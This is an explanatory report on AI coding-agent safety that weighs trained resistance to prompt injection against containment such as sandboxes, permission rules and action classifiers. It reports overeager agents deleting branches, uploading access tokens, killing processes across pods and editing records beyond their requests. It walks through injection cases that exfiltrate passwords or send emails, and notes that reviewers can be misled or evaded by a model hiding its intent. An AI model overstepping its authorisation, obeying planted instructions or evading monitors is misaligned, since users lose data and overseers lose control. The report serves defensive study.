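# Can trained resistance to manipulation replace containment of AI agents?

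## What limits an AI agent, and which of those limits could trained judgment replace?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and acts through tools, such as a shell for running commands, a browser or an email account. Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and repair software on the user's own machine or in the cloud. Agents read a great deal of unvetted text and act on real systems, so one malicious instruction in a file can lead to a deleted database or a stolen password.

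Developers protect agents in two ways. They train the model to ignore manipulation and keep to what its user authorised, which is called trained resistance. They also use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the agent can reach, which is called containment. As models have become harder to manipulate, developers have started to loosen some of these outer limits. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on which limits they loosen, because the limits work in different ways.

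One example illustrates most of these limits. A user asks a coding agent to fix a login bug. The agent opens a project file containing the bug report, which a stranger submitted. Among the technical details, the stranger has planted an instruction to send the database password to an outside web address. The password is in the project's settings file. The user doesn't know about the planted instruction.

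### What happens when the agent reads the file

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one task can take hundreds of tool calls.

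According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, and other code performs the operation and returns the result. Containment is possible because that code can also reject the request.

The same cycle explains why planted instructions work. Once the agent has opened the bug report, the prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's sentence in one sequence of text. Providers label the parts with roles. Bolin lists four, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. But these labels are part of the same sequence, and the model gives them weight only because it has learned to.

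Older software separates instructions from data more firmly than language models do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases. A programmer can send a database its command and its data separately, and the database engine will then never execute the data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and has no built-in distinction between commands and data. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) gives an earlier example, telephone networks that carried voices and control signals on the same line, so that a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies ended that by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s, but current language models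 have no such channel.

Some direct evidence shows how little the role marks do. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal states to detect which role the model assigned to each piece of text. They then deleted every role mark from an ordinary conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 83% on average compared with 85% with the marks, so the role the model assigned depended mostly on how the text sounded. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly describes role labels as good engineering practice but not "a hard security boundary".

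Developers can rebuild the boundary outside the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits a bug-fixing agent into two parts. One part reads the untrusted reports but cannot act. It can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, such as the type of bug and the line where it occurs. The other part chooses the actions and never sees the text of the reports. No attack succeeded in any of the paper's three case studies, but the part that acts has to work from a much less detailed description of the problem.

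### Injections and jailbreaks

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the agent handles, meant to divert it from its user's task. The stranger's sentence is an indirect injection because it arrives through a file, though web pages, emails and tool results can also carry one. A direct injection arrives in the user's own message. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a direct injection as one made by a malicious user and notes that the user may be an innocent victim of an indirect one.

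That definition is a little too narrow. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a hostile prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* counts this as direct injection too, even though the employee meant no harm. It is better to call an injection direct whenever it arrives through the user's prompt, whatever the user intended. Such an injection is hard for the model to resist because it comes with the user's authority, and the model is trained to do what its user asks.

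A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Jacob and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, which undermine the model's safety training, from injections, which subvert its task. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, treated jailbreaking as part of direct injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The difference matters when reading test results, because a model could refuse every request for weapon designs and still obey an injection that tells it to send a password from a settings file to a web address, since sending such values is an everyday programming task.

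### Four ways to the same harmful action

An attacker is only one reason a password might leak. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* names four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and the login bug can illustrate each.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent wants to test its fix, meets a login error, finds the password in the settings file and uses it on the live database. It is trying to help, and it has gone past what the user authorised.
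- **Honest mistake.** The agent takes the live database for a test copy and wipes it before a test.
- **Prompt injection.** The agent follows the stranger's sentence.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent sends the password out in pursuit of a goal of its own.

Anthropic's internal incident log contains many cases of overeager agents. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it was not seeing misaligned models in practice at the time, though it tests every release for misalignment. The list leaves out users who ask for something harmful, from malice or carelessness. Anthropic counts them as a separate risk in its account of containment.

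Trained resistance helps with some of these cases more than others. Training can teach a model to distrust instructions in files and to ask before using a password it comes across. It helps less when the agent goes outside its task by mistake because it has confused one database with another. Containment works regardless of the cause, because a password that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it.

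### Eight protections, from judgment to fixed rules

The protections in the table range from judgment to fixed rules. A probabilistic protection works most of the time, but its result can change with the wording of the text. Ordinary software applies an enforced rule the same way every time, even if the text has persuaded the model.

| Protection | What it does | Kind | Where it would stop the example |
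|---|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Inclines the model to ignore manipulation and keep to its task | Probabilistic | The agent reads the planted sentence and carries on with the bug |
| Injection probe | Scans incoming content and warns the agent about planted instructions | Probabilistic | The agent receives the bug report with a warning attached |
| Action classifier | A separate model allows or blocks each proposed action | Probabilistic | It blocks the request to send the password |
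| Approval prompt | Asks a person to allow one action before it runs | Enforced pause, fallible decision | The user notices the odd request and refuses |
| Permission scope | Fixes which tools, files and commands the agent may use | Enforced | A rule denies access to the settings file |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent's commands to part of the machine, or to a virtual one | Enforced | The settings file lies outside the boundary |
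| Network rules | Limit which outside addresses the agent's commands can contact | Enforced | The connection to the stranger's address fails |
| Withheld credentials | Keep passwords and keys out of the agent's environment | Enforced | There is no password to send |

The injection probe in Claude Code adds a warning to what the model reads but doesn't block anything, so its value depends on how the model responds. The action classifier is more independent of the model. Anthropic describes a case very close to the example, in which a file contains instructions to send the project's secrets to a web address and the agent complies. The classifier is not shown the file and doesn't need it, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

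With an approval prompt, software reliably stops the action and waits for a person to decide, but people often decide without paying much attention. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw.

A permission rule also differs from a request typed into the conversation. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with injection probes and an action classifier. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a boundary. But the message can drop out when the software shortens a long conversation, and Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

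An enforced rule gives certainty only about the actions it covers. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which by default lets shell commands write only to the project folder but read most of the computer. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file tools, which the permission system controls. With those defaults, the sandbox would not keep the agent from reading the password, so the network rule would have to stop the agent from sending it. But Anthropic warns that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read.

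Withholding the credential avoids the difficulty. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and give the agent a substitute with narrower permissions. Neither arrangement helps if the agent needs the password to do its job.

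### The model and its guards

Strictly speaking, trained resistance is what the model does with no outside safeguard running. Companies often report broader results that include the effect of such safeguards. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the two working together. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of aim to extract private information, and they fail because training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, OpenAI built a separate check that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. A count of successful thefts would therefore measure the combined effect of the model and the check.

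Anthropic's terminology adds to the confusion, because its defences at the level of "the model" include classifiers and probes as well as training. Anthropic observes that these defences shape "only what the agent tends to do", which is true of all of them. But a low failure rate for the combined defences does not show that the model would do as well without the classifiers and probes, and a developer who puts the same model into another product may not get them.

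### How often, and how bad

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, and testers count it in two ways. Suppose they build ten scenarios, attack each one a hundred times, and succeed in ten of the thousand attempts. The rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, so it is 10% if all ten successes fell in the same scenario and 100% if each scenario had one. The two counts also differed widely for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark, where Anthropic's figures were about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after a hundred attempts by an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the target responds.

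Neither count measures damage. The most damage an agent could do with the access it has is called its blast radius. If the password in the example opens a test database full of invented customers, the blast radius is small. If it opens the real customer records, the blast radius is large, though the attack success rate is the same. Better resistance to manipulation makes the leak less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would do. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the chance of failure and the blast radius. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of failure, while the blast radius has grown with the agents' abilities and access.

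### Three meanings of "relaxing limits"

A developer who relaxes an agent's limits may be doing any of three things.

Dropping approval prompts lets the agent act without asking but doesn't change the blast radius, because a careless user could have approved everything anyway. Widening permissions expands the blast radius to include whatever the added folders, tools, destinations or credentials let the agent reach. Removing the sandbox lets the agent's commands access almost anything the user's account can.

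Both companies keep the corresponding settings separate. In Codex, an approval policy determines when the agent must ask, and a sandbox mode determines what it can technically do. A user can switch off every prompt and keep the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation describes the action classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". By November 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the usual starting point for interactive sessions in Claude Code. Auto mode drops most approval prompts and leaves the sandbox as a separate choice.

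Dropping the approval prompt and removing the sandbox require different evidence. If tests show that a classifier catches about as many dangerous actions as a tired user does, they support dropping the prompt, which replaces one fallible judge with another, but not removing the sandbox, which replaces a rule that no wording can influence with a fallible judge. If the agent was sandboxed during the tests, the sandbox also limited the harm from its mistakes, and the same error rate could be unacceptable outside it.

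Trained judgment is a natural candidate to replace the approval prompt, because the prompt is a request for someone's judgment. Permission rules are harder to replace. A rule against publishing code without review records a decision that someone made in advance. A good model that can see the details of a case may sometimes decide better, but the user loses the guarantee that code will be reviewed before it is published. Withholding credentials leaves no decision for a model to take over, and it protects the password even if every judgment has gone wrong.

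In practice the settings also overlap, because developers have begun to let models grant exceptions to fixed rules. Codex can ask for permission to act outside its sandbox, and OpenAI offers a mode in which a second agent, instead of the user, reviews the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but the agent can name the addresses a command needs, and the classifier can open them for that one command. In the login-fix example, a network rule would still be in place, but for any address the classifier can open, only the classifier's decision would stop the password from being sent there.

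## Why do developers let a model's judgment stand in for fixed limits?

Developers began relying on a model's judgment mainly because stricter arrangements were failing in practice. Approval prompts required a person to approve every risky step, but many people stopped reading them. Sandboxes are firmer, but they interfere with ordinary work, and some frustrated users respond by turning off every protection. By comparison, having a second model check each action looks like an improvement.

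### From approval prompts to auto mode

When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user is a developer, who can read a shell command and judge what it will do. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The approval rate rose from about 93% to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

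A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the work plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Many also turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% had rules allowing whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

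Even programmers who review an agent's code carefully seem to check its actions less closely. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely.

Anthropic's first remedy was an optional sandbox. Commands that stay inside its boundary need no approval, and permission prompts fell by 84%. But Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe and high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. OpenAI had the same problem with Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the requests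 waiting for a person were often mundane network calls or simple scripts, and that the delays often made long background sessions impossible. Frustrated users then switched to Full Access, which removes the limits enforced by the environment. They also wrote rules as broad as those of Claude Code's users. This is a strong argument for relaxing a limit, since a looser default may protect users more if it keeps them from turning the limits off altogether.

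Fixed rules also cannot account for intent. The same command to delete a branch of a code repository may be what the user wants in one session and a damaging mistake in another. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule against cancelling jobs would have prevented that, but it would also have blocked the cancellations the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues describe the trade as giving up determinism to gain expressivity. But some of what looks like intent is a fact that ordinary software can check, such as whether a repository is public or private.

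Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the mode as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks, but still recommended running it in an isolated environment. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November, it was the default on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for health data still start in manual mode. A project's settings file cannot turn auto mode on, so a downloaded repository cannot relax the checks for whoever opens it.

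Developers have a clear commercial motive. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have adopted it first. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because engineers tired of permission prompts were moving towards bypassing checks entirely. Auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

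### Is an agent like an employee?

Companies give employees access to live databases and customer records, even though a good phishing email can deceive almost anyone. They accept the risk because the work is worth it and employees usually have sound judgment. If an agent is at least as hard to deceive as an employee, it seems odd to hold it to a stricter standard.

Developers do reason this way. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In its phishing exercise, an employee pasted a hostile prompt into Claude Code, and Anthropic remarked that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Trębacz and colleagues want agents like Codex to have the same permissions as employees one day, but add that "we do not live in that future today". They place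 it in the "far future", which could be as soon as late 2026, according to a footnote. In November 2026 OpenAI was still combining sandboxing, Auto-review and activity records to run its own persistent agents.

The comparison with employees does show that perfect resistance is too high a bar, since no employee would meet it. But companies don't rely on employees' judgment alone. They give people separate accounts with limited access, and they often require a second person to review a change before it goes live. An agent in an employee's position would also have its own account and limits, but an agent on a user's machine often works with the user's own access. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions.

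Agents' mistakes are also harder to contain than employees' because copies of a model share the same weaknesses. When a phishing email fools one employee, a colleague may find it suspicious and report it. But an attacker who finds wording that works on a model can try it on everyone who uses that model. In Anthropic's exercise, the same prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. However, a developer who fixes a shared weakness can fix it in every copy.

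Speed matters too. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode stopped it. Although an engineer with a script could do equal damage, an agent working overnight can act on a bad idea before anyone is awake to question it.

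A company can hold employees accountable by questioning, retraining or dismissing them, and employees know this. It can't do this with an agent, so responsibility falls on whoever uses the agent. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) state the principle for code changes as "You land it, you own it". Their team also tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. Both policies are sensible, but together they make people responsible for work they review less and less.

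### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines ordinary software rules with a model's judgment. Anthropic describes the order in which an action meets them:

1. **Rules and harmless tools.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, run at once. The user's own rules also apply here. Auto mode keeps narrow allow rules but sets aside those broad enough to let any code run, because such commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.
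2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and change files in the project folder without review. Anthropic's reason is that version control, which records every change to the code, lets the user inspect the edits afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, describes the same exemption in a version of Claude Code it tested in October.
3. **A quick filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to another agent. In the first stage the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
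4. **A slower decision.** If the filter flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. **After a block.** The agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the run ends.

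The classifier is a general-purpose Claude model, originally Sonnet 4.6 and now Sonnet 5 by default, that follows written instructions. These include more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security, running code from unknown sources and interfering with other people's work. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

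The classifier bases these decisions on the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive tool results, because they could contain planted instructions. It also doesn't receive anything else the agent wrote, because the agent could argue its way past the check, for instance by asserting that the user had implicitly agreed. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the proposed actions, it missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

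Because some material is withheld from the classifier, it often cannot tell who owns what. If the agent proposes to cancel a job, for example, the classifier does not see the search result that shows the job's owner. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts separately, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes.

Auto mode also relies heavily on the user's instructions. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access various agent defences leave open, tested auto mode with a range of tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared in the user's message. This is the intended behaviour when the user means the instruction, but it is a weakness if somebody has deceived them. Anthropic makes an exception for sending code or secrets outside, which the classifier is never supposed to approve. A user who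 wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This exception still depends on the classifier recognising that an action falls into the forbidden category.

### How well auto mode works

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and that auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate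 stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. It missed 116 others, and adding the same testers as a second check would have caught only six of them. This is good evidence that a tired person adds little, but weaker evidence about an engineer at work, because the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose.

Data from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm, meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged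 sessions, so if the safety systems flag more minor problems in one mode, that mode's percentage will be lower.

Miss rates mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a classifier that blocked everything would miss nothing. The March version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions (about nine) and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls.

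With a sample of only 52, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode is a clear improvement for people who run without checks and "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

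Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier under more hostile conditions. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo next ran attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks matters more because it shows that Anthropic had done more than fix the classifier's failures on the examples it was given. A separate test of planted instructions, which Anthropic also commissioned, recorded no successful attack on auto mode.

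An independent test of auto mode produced a very different miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine jobs such as deleting old branches, restarting services and clearing stored files. Each request had a definite right answer, but the items the agent was allowed to touch sat beside very similar ones it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask it to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket when someone else had a job with the same ticket number. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

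The exemption for project files explains part of the miss rate. The test environment kept its job records and stored files inside the project folder, and when the usual command was missing, the agent edited the records directly. The classifier never reviews such edits, so all 51 unsafe ones went through. The exemption does less harm in most software projects, where file edits are easy to inspect and undo. But the miss rate is still 70.3% without those edits, and the classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed.

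The rest of the gap comes from differences between the cases. Anthropic's 52 actions arose by accident in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues built every request to be ambiguous about its scope. They say the two figures are not directly comparable and warn against applying theirs to everyday use. They tested one model on simulated systems in April 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and used a language model to grade the actions. A person who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 44. Still, the pattern of errors is consistent with the classifier lacking information about the system. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a broad group, though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. A mass deletion looks risky from the command alone, but the classifier would need information from the system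 itself to see that a particular job belongs to a colleague.

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has partly accepted auto mode. At its launch, he was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because their results can vary, and wanted a sandbox with fixed file and network limits by default (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August, he agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through and asked for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Later that month, he endorsed the view that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker's attention (Willison, 2026).

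His request for confirmation is reasonable, because Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the favourable studies. That doesn't make the studies wrong, and Anthropic published several unfavourable figures itself. But it chose what to compare auto mode with, mostly inattentive approval or no checks at all. In May 2026 Anthropic called auto mode one layer of defence "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one". In the same article, it said that auto mode exists to compensate where such outer defences are missing. Since August, new users have got auto mode by default, but not the sandbox.

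### Codex keeps the sandbox and changes the reviewer

OpenAI started from a different default, running Codex on the user's machine in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, typically limited to the current project and with network access off. In Auto-review, a mode OpenAI released in April 2026, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

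| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Optional | On by default |
| What the second model reviews | Most actions except reading and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary and other actions that need approval |
| What it receives | User's messages and proposed actions | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning |
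| When repeated blocks stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Like Anthropic's classifier, it therefore depends on interpreting the user's consent correctly.

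The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two companies used different cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July, so the April figures may be out of date.

Of the two designs, only the Codex reviewer receives tool results. Because it does, and can look things up without changing anything, it has a better chance of finding out who owns a job before approving its deletion. But this access also exposes it to text that strangers wrote. OpenAI's human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving a command in some cases, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions,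 since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

In OpenAI's documentation, the user remains the default reviewer and Auto-review is an option. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that the command-line version of 7 August added a single launch setting that hands approvals to Auto-review, which makes it easier to choose. But OpenAI has not presented Auto-review as a reason to drop the sandbox. Bolin (2026), in *Codex サンドボックスの内部* ("Inside the Codex sandbox"), describes training and alignment as the foundation of agent safety, with the sandbox as a further protection. If too many routine requests reach Auto-review, OpenAI advises fixing the boundary, for instance by opening one more folder or allowing one exact command, before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

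## How is resistance to manipulation trained, and can training guarantee it?

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself teach it which instructions to follow and which to ignore. Developers then train it to resist manipulation by teaching it to rank sources of instructions by authority, rewarding it for withstanding attacks in practice tasks, and using other models to find the attacks that still work.

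### Ranking the sources of instructions

OpenAI published an early version of the ranking in April 2024, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed that models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than a stranger's, and ranked the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools such as web search last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. A chatbot set up to sell cars should agree to speak Spanish, for example, but not to sell a car for a dollar.

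The training examples covered instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and instructions that didn't. For the first kind, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different ranks. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For the second kind, they inserted a hostile instruction and trained the model to answer as if that instruction were absent. For web browsing, a second model wrote the hostile instructions and was rewarded whenever it confused the first.

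The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance on every main test, by up to 63%. Resistance also rose by up to 34% on attacks that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. But the trained model refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to work.

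Later work has refined both the ranking and the examples. OpenAI added a separate rank for developers, between the system message and the user. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and accounts for the severity of each violation during training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each, producing one answer that obeys the first instruction and one that obeys the second. The model learns which answer to prefer.

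### A training case and its reward

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used this method at OpenAI to train models to rank instructions. They built small tasks that a short program can grade, because a grader model can be fooled.

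In one type of task, the system message contains a PIN and an order never to reveal it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message to try to extract the PIN. A model trained only on these cases could score perfectly by refusing whenever a PIN or password came up. Guo and colleagues therefore added cases in which the information isn't secret and the request only looks forbidden.

| System message | Model's answer | Result |
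|---|---|---|
| The PIN is secret | Reveals the PIN | Fails |
| The PIN is secret | Keeps the PIN back | Earns the reward |
| The password is not confidential | Refuses to give it | Fails |
| The password is not confidential | Gives it | Earns the reward |

When Guo and colleagues trained a model without the added cases, it scored 0.61 for helpfulness on safety-related conversations, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on the full set.

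Agents need longer practice tasks. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes training Claude on simulated web content that contains injections and rewarding it for identifying them and refusing to comply. The article also gives an example that would suit this training. A user asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward confidential messages to an outside address. A successful run would draft the replies and forward nothing. The grader would have to check the agent's actions as well as its text.

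### Attackers that supply the training data

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist them, so Guo and colleagues had the attacking model write new ones during training. It drafted a message, tried it on the current version of the target, and revised it based on the result, within a fixed number of tries. The final draft became a training case. The attacking model didn't learn from one case to the next, but its attacks still became harder to resist because it was testing them on a stronger target each time.

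OpenAI went further with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, and trained the attacker too. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that can test an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, including reasoning hidden from outsiders. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work best. In one of them, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. By late December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained against newly discovered attacks. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its tests with human testers or in outside reports.

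How much this training helps depends on the attacker. On OpenAI's internal collection of fixed injection attacks, the training in *IH-Challenge* raised the share that GPT-5-Mini resisted from 44% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on tasks like those in the training set and let them revise their attempts. These people succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model. Against the trained model, they succeeded on 11.7% and averaged about 52 attempts per task. The two tests measured different things, but people could still manipulate the model despite its perfect score on the fixed attacks. When Guo and colleagues stopped training the model and trained an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

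### Does the model know who is speaking?

A model can resist an injection by recognising a familiar kind of attack, or by correctly working out that the text came from a web page and carries no authority. The second ability would protect it much better against new attacks. Ye and colleagues, whose classifiers detect the role a model assigns to each piece of text, argue that current models rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks.

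Ye and colleagues took users' messages from real conversations and relabelled them as tool results. In four open models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text was a user's. The researchers then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file by planting a command. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the model was least inclined to treat the planted command as the user's, and 70% in the group where it was most inclined.

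Training a model to recognise more attacks helps, but it can also make the model refuse honest requests. A model that learns to treat uploads as dangerous, for example, may refuse one that its user asked for. *IH-Challenge* training improved resistance to several kinds of attack that the model had not practised on, so the model had learned more than a list of examples. It may still have learned broader patterns of attack instead of a reliable way to tell who is speaking. Ye and colleagues did not examine what this training does inside a model, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

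### Instructions the user wants followed

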